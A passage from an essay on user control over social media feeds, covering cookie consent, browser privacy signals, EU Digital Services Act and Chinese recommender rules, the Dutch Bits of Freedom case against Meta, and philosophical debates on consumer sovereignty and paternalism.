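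Companies have taken advantage of this. Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five common banner systems. Only 11.8% met three basic conditions: users had to take an explicit action to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. Half had no "reject all" button. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) covers a study that found manipulative designs on 297 of 300 news websites.

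Some people will still make an effort for something they care about. In the German experiment, people who needed five or six extra clicks to refuse pre-ticked cookies refused about as often as people who had a simple "Decline" button. The nurse might be equally determined to get rid of political arguments. But if a platform shows her a list of interests with everything switched on and she leaves it unchanged, it shouldn't conclude that she approves of the list.

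### One answer for many companies

Some privacy choices have gone better. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt is one plain question with two possible answers. If the user refuses, the operating system withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognize the phone. Users can also refuse all such requests in advance with a single setting. Apple can't technically block every other method of tracking, and it isn't neutral, because it sells advertising itself. But users don't have to trust the app to carry out a refusal, at least for the identifier.

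Browser signals go further by sending one answer to every website. Companies covered by California's privacy rules must treat one such signal, the Global Privacy Control, as a request not to sell or share a person's data. A state law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal from January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to respect choices that people make in their browsers.

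Earlier signals had little effect because companies could ignore them. Do Not Track let people ask every website to stop tracking them, but websites didn't have to comply. Under the more ambitious Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), websites would publish their policies in a machine-readable form, and browsers would compare them with each user's preferences. Microsoft built P3P into its browsers, but Nouwens and colleagues report that it never caught on, partly because it was too complex for ordinary website owners and partly because regulators didn't press browser companies to use it.

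| Mechanism | Answers a person has to give | What makes companies comply |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | At least one per website | Regulators, who have often failed to |
| Do Not Track | One per browser | Nothing |
| Apple's prompt | One per app, or one for all | The operating system, backed by Apple's rules |
| Global Privacy Control | One per browser | California law, for the companies it covers |
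| US Do Not Call Registry | One per telephone number | Federal law |

With the more successful mechanisms, users answer only a few simple questions, and someone other than the company that wants the data helps enforce the answers. The Do Not Call Registry works for people who want no sales calls, but people can't use it to accept calls only from garden centres.

### How far feeds resemble privacy

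Economists distinguish between goods people can judge before buying, those they can judge only by using them, and those they can't judge even afterwards. McDonald and Cranor apply this distinction to privacy, where a policy is supposed to let people judge a website before they give it their data. Without reliable information, a person may never learn which company passed on her address. A feed is much easier to judge by using it. If the nurse asks for cookery and gets car reviews, she finds out within minutes and can try again.

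| | Privacy consent | Feed control |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a bad result | Often impossible | Usually quick, except for hidden posts and slow effects |
| Changes of mind | Seldom | Often for tastes, seldom for firm exclusions |
| Companies involved | Hundreds, mostly unfamiliar | A handful |
| Timing of the question | Before the person can read the page | When the person opens the settings or reacts to a post |

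The number of companies matters a great deal. Among the British websites that listed the outside companies receiving visitors' data, the median list had 315 names, but the nurse probably knows the name of every app whose feed she would like to change. A cookie banner also blocks the article she came to read, whereas she isn't trying to get past the feed control to reach something else.

Feed controls, however, need more upkeep than privacy choices. Someone who dislikes tracking this year will probably dislike it next year, so one refusal can last, whereas someone who asked for marathon training videos in spring may be sick of them by autumn. Quick feedback also doesn't help with posts the system wrongly hides or changes users fail to notice.

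A list of inferred interests can be useful even to people who never edit it. Susser similarly argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019) that notices are worth keeping even if the law stops treating them as a basis for consent, because they are one of the few established ways of making data practices visible. A user who sees that an app lists "weight loss" among her interests learns something about the app, as does a journalist to whom she sends a screenshot.

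### The yearly cost of tending five feeds

The time needed to look after several feeds depends on how long they take to set up and how often the user adjusts them:

hours per year = number of feeds × (minutes to set up + adjustments per year × minutes per adjustment) ÷ 60

The next table applies this to someone with five feeds, using invented numbers. The last two columns show how much better the feeds would have to become to make up for the effort. This assumes that each minute she spends in the settings replaces a minute of scrolling worth as much to her as any other.

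| Habit | Set-up per feed | Each adjustment | Hours a year | Improvement needed at 60 minutes' use a day | Improvement needed at 10 minutes' use a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts monthly | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1.4 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Adjusts weekly | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 9.5 | 3% | 19% |
| Renews requests every three days | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 22 | 6% | 57% |

Even the most demanding habit takes less than a tenth of the time McDonald and Cranor estimated for reading privacy policies. It takes closer to the 26 hours that, by their account, the average American taxpayer spent on federal income tax returns in 2000. Few people would choose to do that much extra work, but a habit that takes nine and a half hours a year requires less than two minutes a day.

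The effort is easier to justify for people who use their feeds heavily. Someone who spends an hour a day on them needs only a 3% improvement to make up for the time spent on weekly adjustments, and a working control could plausibly provide that. Someone who looks for ten minutes a day would need 19%, and could sensibly leave the settings alone or change just one. Premise 6 may therefore hold for the people with the most to gain but not for many occasional users. Heavy users don't necessarily want to adjust settings, though. The nurse watches forty minutes of arguments because she is tired, and her tiredness is also a good reason not to adjust sliders.

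These calculations include the time users spend but not their annoyance. They also assume that people will do what is worth the effort. But participants in the *Compass* trial seldom adjusted their feeds without a prompt, even though they had volunteered and had only one feed to manage. A person with five feeds, each with its own menu, would probably do less.

A company can considerably reduce the time a control takes without weakening it. If requests lasted until the user changed them, the person in the bottom row would not have to renew them every three days. If she adjusted her feeds monthly, at two minutes each time, her total would fall from 22 hours to under four.

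### Handing the work to software

Nouwens and colleagues suggest that people could delegate detailed choices to a browser, software that predicts their answers, a trusted organization or a knowledgeable friend. They don't conclude from their 17 specific answers that such choices should disappear. Language models make delegation more practical than it was in the days of P3P, because software can now interpret an ordinary sentence and doesn't need every website to describe itself in a special code. The nurse could tell one assistant what she wants, and it could adjust all five apps.

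Software can save a user work without serving her wishes. Utz and colleagues mention a browser extension called "I don't care about cookies", which removes consent banners. Many websites track visitors unless they object, so the extension often spares people the question but lets the tracking go ahead. An assistant that dismissed a platform's questions by accepting its suggestions would be just as convenient and would serve the user's wishes no better.

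Managing feeds is also harder for an assistant than managing privacy. A browser can store "do not sell my data" and repeat it for years, but tastes change, so the assistant would have to keep asking the nurse questions or infer the answers from what she watches. Asking too often would repeat the problem with cookie banners, while too much inference would bring back the original problem, in which software treats forty minutes of watching arguments as evidence that she likes them. A reasonable compromise would be to infer small preferences but ask before reversing anything she has explicitly said.

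The assistant would also need the platforms' cooperation, since a platform could block automated changes to its settings or give them little weight. The history of Do Not Track suggests that a nonbinding request from the user's software won't be enough if complying costs the company money.

Firm exclusions are the best candidates for a single signal that every app must obey. A woman who doesn't want to see baby photographs on any platform after a miscarriage shouldn't have to say so five times, or again every three days. Like a refusal of tracking or sales calls, her wish is simple, unlikely to change soon and the same everywhere. Recognizing a baby photograph is harder than withholding an identifier, so some would still get through. A button beside the post is probably enough for a passing interest in ceramics, which may suit one app and not another, and does little harm if the system gets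 it wrong.

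## Laws that require a choice of recommender

Websites could ignore Do Not Track because no law required them to obey it, but the European Union and China have made some user control over feeds compulsory. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require a similar option and also let people delete the interests an app has assigned to them. If people rarely use controls mainly because companies hide or weaken them, laws like these should help a good deal.

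### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the DSA in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Three of its articles concern choice over feeds.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions | Any design that stops short of this |
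| 27 | Online platforms that use recommenders | An explanation of the main ranking parameters and, where several options exist, a way to switch between them at any time | Whether to offer more than one option |
| 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | At least one option for each recommender that is not based on profiling | Which option is the default, and how good the alternative is |

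Article 27 requires the explanation to give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but not the numerical weights. It is stricter about the switch, which must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking appears, so a switch three menus deep would not comply.

The DSA uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her interests or behaviour. A list of the most popular videos in a country involves no profiling. It is less clear how a court would classify a feed that ranked posts only by requests the user had typed, because it would infer nothing from her behaviour but would still process personal data about her interests. The law distinguishes profiled feeds from non-profiled ones, whereas the case for explicit control depends on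 the difference between what people say they want and what a system infers they want.

A platform can comply with all three articles and still rank nearly every feed by engagement. The profiled feed can remain the default, and the alternative can be dull. The articles also don't give users a right to choose the ranking objective. Instagram has to explain its main parameters to the nurse, but it doesn't have to let her make comments count for less. It also doesn't have to offer topic lists or accept typed requests, so the tools launched since late 2025 go beyond what the articles require.

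### The feed that kept switching back

Meta already had a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, took it to court. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) explains that Meta did not display the option prominently and that its apps returned to the profiled feed after the user closed them. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European organizations complained to the Irish regulator, which oversees Meta because its European company is in Ireland. When talks with Meta also failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order.

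According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, it complained that the non-profiled feed was hard to reach, that the apps kept overriding people's choice of it, that nobody could make that choice permanent, and that people who chose it lost useful features.

On 2 October 2025, the court ruled that making people choose the non-profiled feed again every time they open the app is incompatible with the wording of Article 27. It reasoned that selecting that feed takes a deliberate action, and that users do not decide to give it up by opening another part of the app. The court also found that having to choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy", contrary to Article 25. It connected this autonomy to the freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to elections.

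If the nurse opened Instagram ten times a day and had to change the feed each time, she would make the same choice 3,650 times a year, which could lead to choice fatigue. At five seconds each, those choices would take about five hours. Persistence would be harder than finding the time, because a single lapse when she was tired would put her back in the feed she was trying to avoid.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users. Meta had to preserve a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when the user moved around the app or closed it. It also had to make the option easy to reach in the parts of Facebook and Instagram where it was hard to find, including Reels and the home page of Instagram's Android app.

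According to Fabbri, Meta objected to this timetable by arguing that any order should lapse after the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to do anything. Fabbri concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all, but lawyers often plead alternative arguments without expecting to win them all.

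On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the order until the end of the year. Dutch voters went to the polls without the changes it required, although the election was what had made the case so urgent. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. The appeal court later acknowledged that the two-week deadline had been unrealistic, but Meta needed far less than the six months it had claimed as a minimum.

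### What the appeal decided

The appeal judgment of 10 March 2026 is a weaker precedent than it may appear. Bits of Freedom reports that Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) records that Meta still disagreed with the finding that it had broken the DSA, but would contest it later in full proceedings. The appeal judges therefore never had to examine the reasoning about choice fatigue, and mainly decided that the case was still urgent and that the penalty was too low.

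Bits of Freedom lost on some points. It argued that the small "v" beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure a sign that users could switch feeds, but the judges found it plausible that people recognize the symbol as a drop-down menu. They also declined to consider the complaint about lost features, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. This leaves a considerable gap, because a company could make the chronological feed permanent and easy to find but unpleasant to use.

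Meta would owe Bits of Freedom a penalty payment of €100,000 a day only if it failed to comply. The District Court capped the total at €5 million, and the appeal court raised the cap to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Golunova gives the wrong impression by calling the daily sum a fine, as does Blik op Nieuws' *Dwangsommen voor Meta tot 10 miljoen euro voor aanpassing Facebook en Instagram* by describing the higher amount as money that Meta must pay.

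Whether Meta owes anything depends on whether it complied on time. It missed the extended deadline by six days, which would cost it at most €600,000. But about 4% of users were not due to see the changes until mid-March, which Meta attributed to technical problems it was still fixing. The total would be much larger if a court also counted that delay.

Bits of Freedom spent months checking Meta's apps. In the organization's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Rejo Zenger explains that this was difficult because Meta often shows different groups of users different versions of the same screen to see which works best. When testers saw an unexpected version, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a failure to follow the order. With help from users and from legal and technical experts, they concluded in August 2026 that Meta now appeared to comply with every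 order. Few individuals could have done this themselves, and it would be even harder to check how much weight Meta gives to a request for less politics.

In May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law but does not reconsider the facts. The appeal was still pending in late August. Fabbri expects a ruling for Bits of Freedom to influence how other EU countries apply Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta might let it bring back the old design in the Netherlands. Meta argues that European regulators, not national courts, should decide these questions, though Fabbri points out that the DSA allows private cases too. A Meta spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with the DSA, according to TechRider's *Meta, obligată să schimbe feed-ul pe Facebook și Instagram*.

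### From choice to the design of the feed

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, based its recent findings about TikTok's design on Articles 34 and 35, which concern risk rather than user choice. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) explains that very large platforms must identify the systemic risks of their services, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take appropriate, proportionate and effective measures against them. A platform can break these rules even if it offers every choice the DSA requires.

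In February 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. It also considered the existing controls too weak, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls required time and skill from parents.

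TikTok's time limits are thus open to the same objection as the nurse's limit, which failed because she could lift it at eleven at night. Isola notes that TikTok's risk reports list the 60-minute default for minors as a protection, although it barely reduced teenagers' use in TikTok's own tests. The Commission suggested changing the basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*).

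In July 2026, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. According to Fabbri, the Commission found that Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as highly personalized recommendations encourage people to keep scrolling on "autopilot". Meta's risk reports had left it open to this criticism because, as Isola found, they treat wellbeing as something that affects every kind of risk, not as a separate risk, and don't separately analyze harm from features designed to increase engagement.

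On 6 November 2026, the European Commission turned to TikTok's ranking. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more of them. An official quoted by the Armenian news site mitk.am said this was the first time the Commission had directly addressed engagement-based recommendation. Another official said the investigation focused on mental health rather than radicalization because the evidence was strongest there.

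The Commission's legal objection to TikTok's "Not interested" button closely resembles premise 5. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. It also considers TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed insufficient.

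Clubic's *C'est quoi ces «rabbit holes» dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* reports that investigators read TikTok's risk assessments and internal documents and interviewed specialists in recommenders and mental health. The Commission may therefore have better evidence about the weights than any outside researcher. But its finding is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Kaplan and colleagues measured for "Not interested", unless the button works well only for people who press it repeatedly, as the study's automated accounts did.

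TikTok rejects the findings. It told Reuters that they distort how the platform works and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", as quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could also offer binding commitments, as it did to close a case about advertising transparency in December 2025. The Commission is separately investigating similar loops on Facebook and Instagram, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026).

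The risk rules give regulators more power over ranking than Article 38 does, but are more open to challenge. In a briefing on the February findings, the law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the Commission may legitimately force a platform to redesign itself if this could destroy the platform's value to creators and advertisers, and what the Commission would need to prove. A court can check fairly easily whether a setting is kept after the user closes the app, but would have much more trouble deciding whether a change to the ranking weights was a proportionate response to a risk of sadness.

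### What dropping viewing time would do

The three invented posts from the scoring example show why the Commission's suggestions could have very different effects. The next table lists the posts' scores after removing the weight of 2 on viewing time, tripling the penalty of 20 for a likely hide, or doing both.

| Change | Friend's photo | Rant about parking | Puncture guide | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
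| None | 0.82 | 1.54 | 1.20 | Rant |
| Viewing time removed | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.40 | Rant |
| Penalty for hiding tripled | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Puncture guide |
| Both | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.20 | Friend's photo |

Removing only viewing time from the formula leaves the rant on top because people comment on it. The puncture guide falls from second place to last because people watch a useful guide to the end but have little reason to comment on it. Giving more weight to rejection does what the user would want in this example, and it helps the guide more if viewing time stays in the formula.

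Ignoring viewing time could break the loop for the people the Commission is most concerned about. A girl with an eating disorder might watch diet videos for an hour without liking, sharing or hiding any of them, which would leave viewing time as almost the only signal the system had. A narrower rule, such as ignoring viewing time only for sensitive subjects or after someone has asked to see less of a topic, might therefore do less damage to the rest of the feed. TikTok would still have to recognize those subjects reliably.

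### Why so few people choose the non-profiled feed

An unnamed official quoted by mitk.am said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalized feed. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) puts TikTok's users in the EU at 170 million, so 0.2% would be about 340,000 people. Mitk.am doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, and it may include only people who had the setting on at the time or everyone who had ever tried it.

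Either way, the 0.2% figure depends on what the alternative offers. When TikTok announced the option in August 2023, Tubefilter (2023) reported that people who turned personalization off would see videos popular in their area and videos from accounts they followed. Someone who wanted to avoid diet videos would also have to give up tailored cookery, football and comedy, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would choose a ranked feed that could be adjusted at their request.

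By contrast, Gauthier and colleagues found 24% of X users on the chronological feed, more than a hundred times TikTok's share. Many people on X follow journalists and news organizations whose latest posts they want to see, whereas TikTok's appeal depends much more on videos from strangers. The gap may therefore reflect what people want from each app as much as how easily they can find the switch.

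The Dutch case could provide a better test because the chronological feed stayed largely the same while Meta made it easier to reach and stopped overriding people's choice of it. If the share of Dutch users on that feed rose sharply after 6 January 2026 and the share in Belgium did not, the old design was probably suppressing demand. If the two shares stayed close together, the sceptic's claim that people prefer the profiled feed would look stronger. Meta could also compare Dutch users who received the change in January with those who had to wait, as long as technical problems did not make the second group unusual.

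Fabbri ends his account with the same question, whether people who get more control will use it. The Commission didn't claim to know either, and in August 2025 it invited bids for models of how users interact with recommenders, including how often they switch to a non-profiled feed or change other settings. By then, very large platforms had been offering such feeds for about two years.

### China's rules on algorithmic recommendation

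China regulated the same choice earlier and more broadly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services*, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules cover personalized feeds, search results, rankings and the software that assigns delivery jobs.

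Article 17 requires providers to give users either an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the provider must stop providing it immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the system uses for recommendations. These duties don't depend on a platform having tens of millions of users, as those in Article 38 of the DSA do.

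The right to delete tags is closer to the newer topic controls than anything in the DSA's three articles on choice is. The nurse could remove "political arguments" and keep her cookery videos, instead of giving up personalization. How much this would change her feed depends on how the recommender works. If it uses her tags to fetch matching videos, deleting one could have a large effect. But many systems predict her behaviour directly from a long record of what she has watched, and might keep recommending the same arguments if she deleted the tag but the record remained. The provisions don't specify how long a deletion must last or how much the feed has to change.

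Other articles apply whatever settings a person has chosen. Article 8 requires providers to review their algorithms regularly and forbids models that violate the law or ethics, for example by inducing addiction or excessive spending. Article 18 forbids using algorithmic recommendation to induce internet addiction in minors. Neither article sets a measure of addiction, such as hours of use or failed attempts to stop, so regulators have wide discretion and companies can't easily tell when an engaging feed becomes unlawful.

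The provisions also serve political aims. They require providers to promote "mainstream values" and to manage what appears in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches. A Chinese user who switches off personalization stops the company from using her profile, but the state still influences what the company shows to everyone. Fukuyama argued for middleware because he thought no single body should have that power over political content, and a right to delete one's tags doesn't disperse it.

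### Enforcement by campaign

Chinese regulators have enforced the provisions partly through campaigns, in which they tell companies to inspect themselves and then check the results. The Cyberspace Administration ran one on algorithms in 2022 and began another in November 2024 with the same three government bodies. The second campaign targeted specific problems, including feeds that show people ever more of the same thing, manipulated trending lists, pressure on delivery workers and price discrimination.

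The 2024 notice from Chinese regulators is unusually direct about explicit control. It bars platforms from forcing users to choose interest tags and from pushing highly similar content that induces addiction. Platforms must also provide functions such as "Not interested" and ensure that they reduce how often the content appears. This requirement came two years before the European Commission criticized TikTok's version of the button.

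The notice also suggests that the original rules had not solved the problem, since regulators would have had little reason to repeat the point if the controls worked well. But it doesn't measure the controls' effect, and a campaign can lead companies to add a menu, publish an explanation or remove a notorious feature without changing most people's feeds. The provisions also don't require companies to publish how many people switch recommendations off, so China has no official equivalent of even the Commission's rough figure. Researchers could learn more by running matched accounts on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and deleting the same tag from half of them.

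The fines in the provisions are small for a large company. For breaches of Articles 8 and 17 that other laws don't cover, regulators can issue a warning and order a correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about €12,000). The suspension is a much greater threat than the fine. The European Commission can impose far larger fines, but had imposed none on TikTok by November 2026, according to mitk.am.

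### What each system leaves to the user

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Feed without a profile | Very large platforms must offer one | Providers must offer one or an off switch |
| Editing the profile | Not required by Articles 25, 27 or 38 | Users can select or delete tags |
| Default | Profiled feed allowed | Profiled feed allowed |
| Ranking objective | Company chooses, subject to the rules on risk | Company chooses, subject to bans and political duties |
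| Harmful design | Company must assess and reduce systemic risks | Models that induce addiction are illegal |
| Ways to enforce | Commission, national regulators and private lawsuits | Mainly regulators and their campaigns |

Both systems started with a switch and then moved towards regulating the ranking for everyone. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that the November findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The move towards regulating the ranking does not necessarily mean that choice has failed, because a law can protect a vulnerable teenager who never opens the settings and also let an adult choose to see less politics. But if the official's figure is right, relying only on the switch would have done nothing for about 99.8% of TikTok's users.

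The Dutch case is a good argument for legal duties that outsiders can check. Bits of Freedom could show that the app forgot a choice, the court could order Meta to remember it, and testers could see whether Meta had done so. A request for "less politics" is harder to enforce because nobody has agreed how much less is enough. Lawmakers could require a measurable result, such as cutting a rejected topic by at least 80% for 30 days compared with matched accounts that made no request. Companies would then argue over which posts belonged to the topic, but that dispute would be easier to settle than one about a secret ranking weight.

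Neither law gives people a right to a personalized feed that prioritizes their instructions over their clicks. The Dutch nurse can now keep a chronological feed, and a Chinese nurse can delete a tag, but the company still decides how much weight to give a request for less politics. The Commission's proposal for TikTok would come closer, because users could keep a personalized feed that gives real weight to "Not interested". It would affect only people who press the button, unless TikTok also changed the feed for everyone else.

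## Consumer sovereignty and paternalism

In its complaint about TikTok, the European Commission assumes that a recommender should follow a user's request to see less of something even when her viewing contradicts it. But her request can also conflict with her interests, and then someone has to decide which the recommender should serve. Defenders of engagement ranking and advocates of explicit control both answer that users should decide, and both can appeal to the economic principle of consumer sovereignty.

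### Two claims to the consumer's authority

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's choices should decide what is produced for them or shown to them. The economist William Hutt coined the term in 1936. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, explains that it rests on an analogy between buying goods and voting. For Hutt, consumers are sovereign as long as they haven't handed political institutions the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. A reviewer in *The Economic Journal* could not understand the idea, and the economist Jacob Viner thought Hutt should have used the familiar term "individual sovereignty".

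The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* distinguishes a descriptive sense, in which production ultimately serves consumers' wants, from a normative one. Hutt, who held the normative view, claimed that an economy's achievements can be measured only by how far they respond to "consumers' will" (quoted in DBx, 2019, *Quotation of the Day*).

A defender of engagement ranking can say that every view is a vote and that the recommender simply counts the votes. An advocate of explicit control can reply that a request for less politics is also a vote, and that a company that gives it little weight is overruling the consumer. Hutt's principle provides no rule for deciding whether a person's choices of content or their choices about the feed should prevail when the two conflict.

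Feeds are also a poor match for shopping. Shoppers can usually inspect a product before they pay, but people often have to watch a video to find out what it is like, and by then the platform has recorded the viewing time. On a free service, advertisers are the paying customers. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, adds that Hutt was mainly concerned with power in a free society and gave little attention to maximizing consumers' welfare. On that view, the objection to engagement ranking is that the company decides which behaviour counts as a vote and how much each vote is worth.

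### A tired nurse who asks for news

The nurse who watches arguments asked for less politics both when she was rested and when she was tired, so her requests were consistent. A colleague on her ward is a harder case because she asks for serious news at breakfast but skips it after a late shift and watches otter videos. If the app shows her news then anyway, it may be respecting her wishes, or it may be acting paternalistically, which means overriding or steering someone's choice for their own good.

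John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that adults care more about their own lives than outsiders do and know far more about them, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. He allowed outsiders to advise, argue or plead, but not to compel people for their own good. Mill did allow someone to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which protects people from choices they don't understand or don't make voluntarily. Hard paternalism overrides even informed, voluntary choices. The colleague understands what she is choosing when she watches otter videos, so Mill would let the app remind her about the news but not withhold the videos.

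Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a milder kind, libertarian paternalism, which steers people but leaves every option open. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". By this they mean what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An app following this advice would put news first if the colleague would choose it under those conditions, and would keep the otters a swipe away.

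Her request may also express what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. In a 1971 article, he contrasted two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one also wants not to act on that craving, while the other is happy to act on it. The colleague might ask for news because she enjoys it, or because she wishes she did. In the second case, her clicks on otters are the behaviour she hopes to change, so using them to correct her request would defeat its purpose. But Frankfurt was explaining free will rather than welfare, and critics have asked why a desire should have more authority merely because it is about another desire. Her wish to enjoy news, for example, may have come from a snobbish friend.

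The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid deciding which of a person's conflicting choices should count. As Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's method, it first ranks one option above another only if irrelevant circumstances don't change the person's choice between them. It can then discard "suspect" choices, made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her intentions.

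| Choice between | At breakfast | After a late shift | Better for her, counting both | Better for her, discarding late choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and otters | News | Otters | No answer | News |
| Otters and political arguments | Otters | Otters | Otters | Otters |
| News and political arguments | News | Arguments | No answer | News |

If the app counts both sets of choices, it will favor otters over arguments, which is useful but doesn't settle the original conflict. Discarding the late choices settles it only by assuming that tiredness impairs her judgment, when tiredness also gives her a good reason to want something undemanding.

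### Whether the reflective self has the true preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues take a side in this conflict by treating the reflective self's preferences as the "actual" ones in their two-selves model. Infante and colleagues object to this kind of assumption in economics. They say economists engage in "preference purification" when they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that economists who do this imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how that agent forms its preferences.

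Infante and colleagues use two imagined cafeteria customers to test the idea that removing a person's errors would reveal a fixed preference. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still have no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can take whichever is at the front without making a mistake. Removing Joe's errors therefore needn't reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

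Even with perfect information about news and otters, the colleague might likewise not know how much being well informed is worth compared with half an hour's rest. Breakfast is not a neutral time to ask her, either. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. A choice made in advance can reflect how the person feels while making it, so being rested may affect the colleague's breakfast request as much as being tired affects her evening viewing.

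Defenders of purification reply that they don't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases its defence on structural rationality (roughly, that a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on any particular process of reasoning. But people can often make their attitudes consistent in more than one way. Infante and colleagues cite the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his choices between two pairs of gambles broke the rules of his own theory. He reframed the gambles until one choice looked like an error, then reversed it. He was content with the result, but that doesn't prove he had discovered what he preferred all along. The people GPT-5 interviewed about their ideal feeds may have been in a similar position.

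Kleinberg's arithmetic still holds under this critique, but "utility" in the model is the reflective self's judgment of the session, and one can reasonably ask why that judgment should be final. Treating it as final is easier to justify for some people than for others. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two selves may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. People who pay to keep a time limit on their apps are more like these drug users than the colleague is.

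Thoma (2020) asks how welfare economics can remain anti-paternalist when people's choices are inconsistent. Sugden values people's opportunities without trying to work out which preferences lie behind their choices. Jason Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes this as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could agree to. An app following this approach could give a user a news feed and an otter feed, let her switch with one tap, and ask whether she wants a different one first after late shifts. A mistake would do little harm, and she could correct it the next day. The approach works less well for someone who wants fewer options at eleven at night.

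### A user who asks for content that harms her

Sometimes a person's words and behaviour agree but conflict with her interests. Stray and colleagues consider a user who asks to see diet videos, when the platform can infer that she has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos are bad for people like her. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for the platform to thwart her request. Engagement ranking would keep showing her the videos because she watches them. Explicit control could make matters worse, since a system that gave her request more weight would show her more of them.

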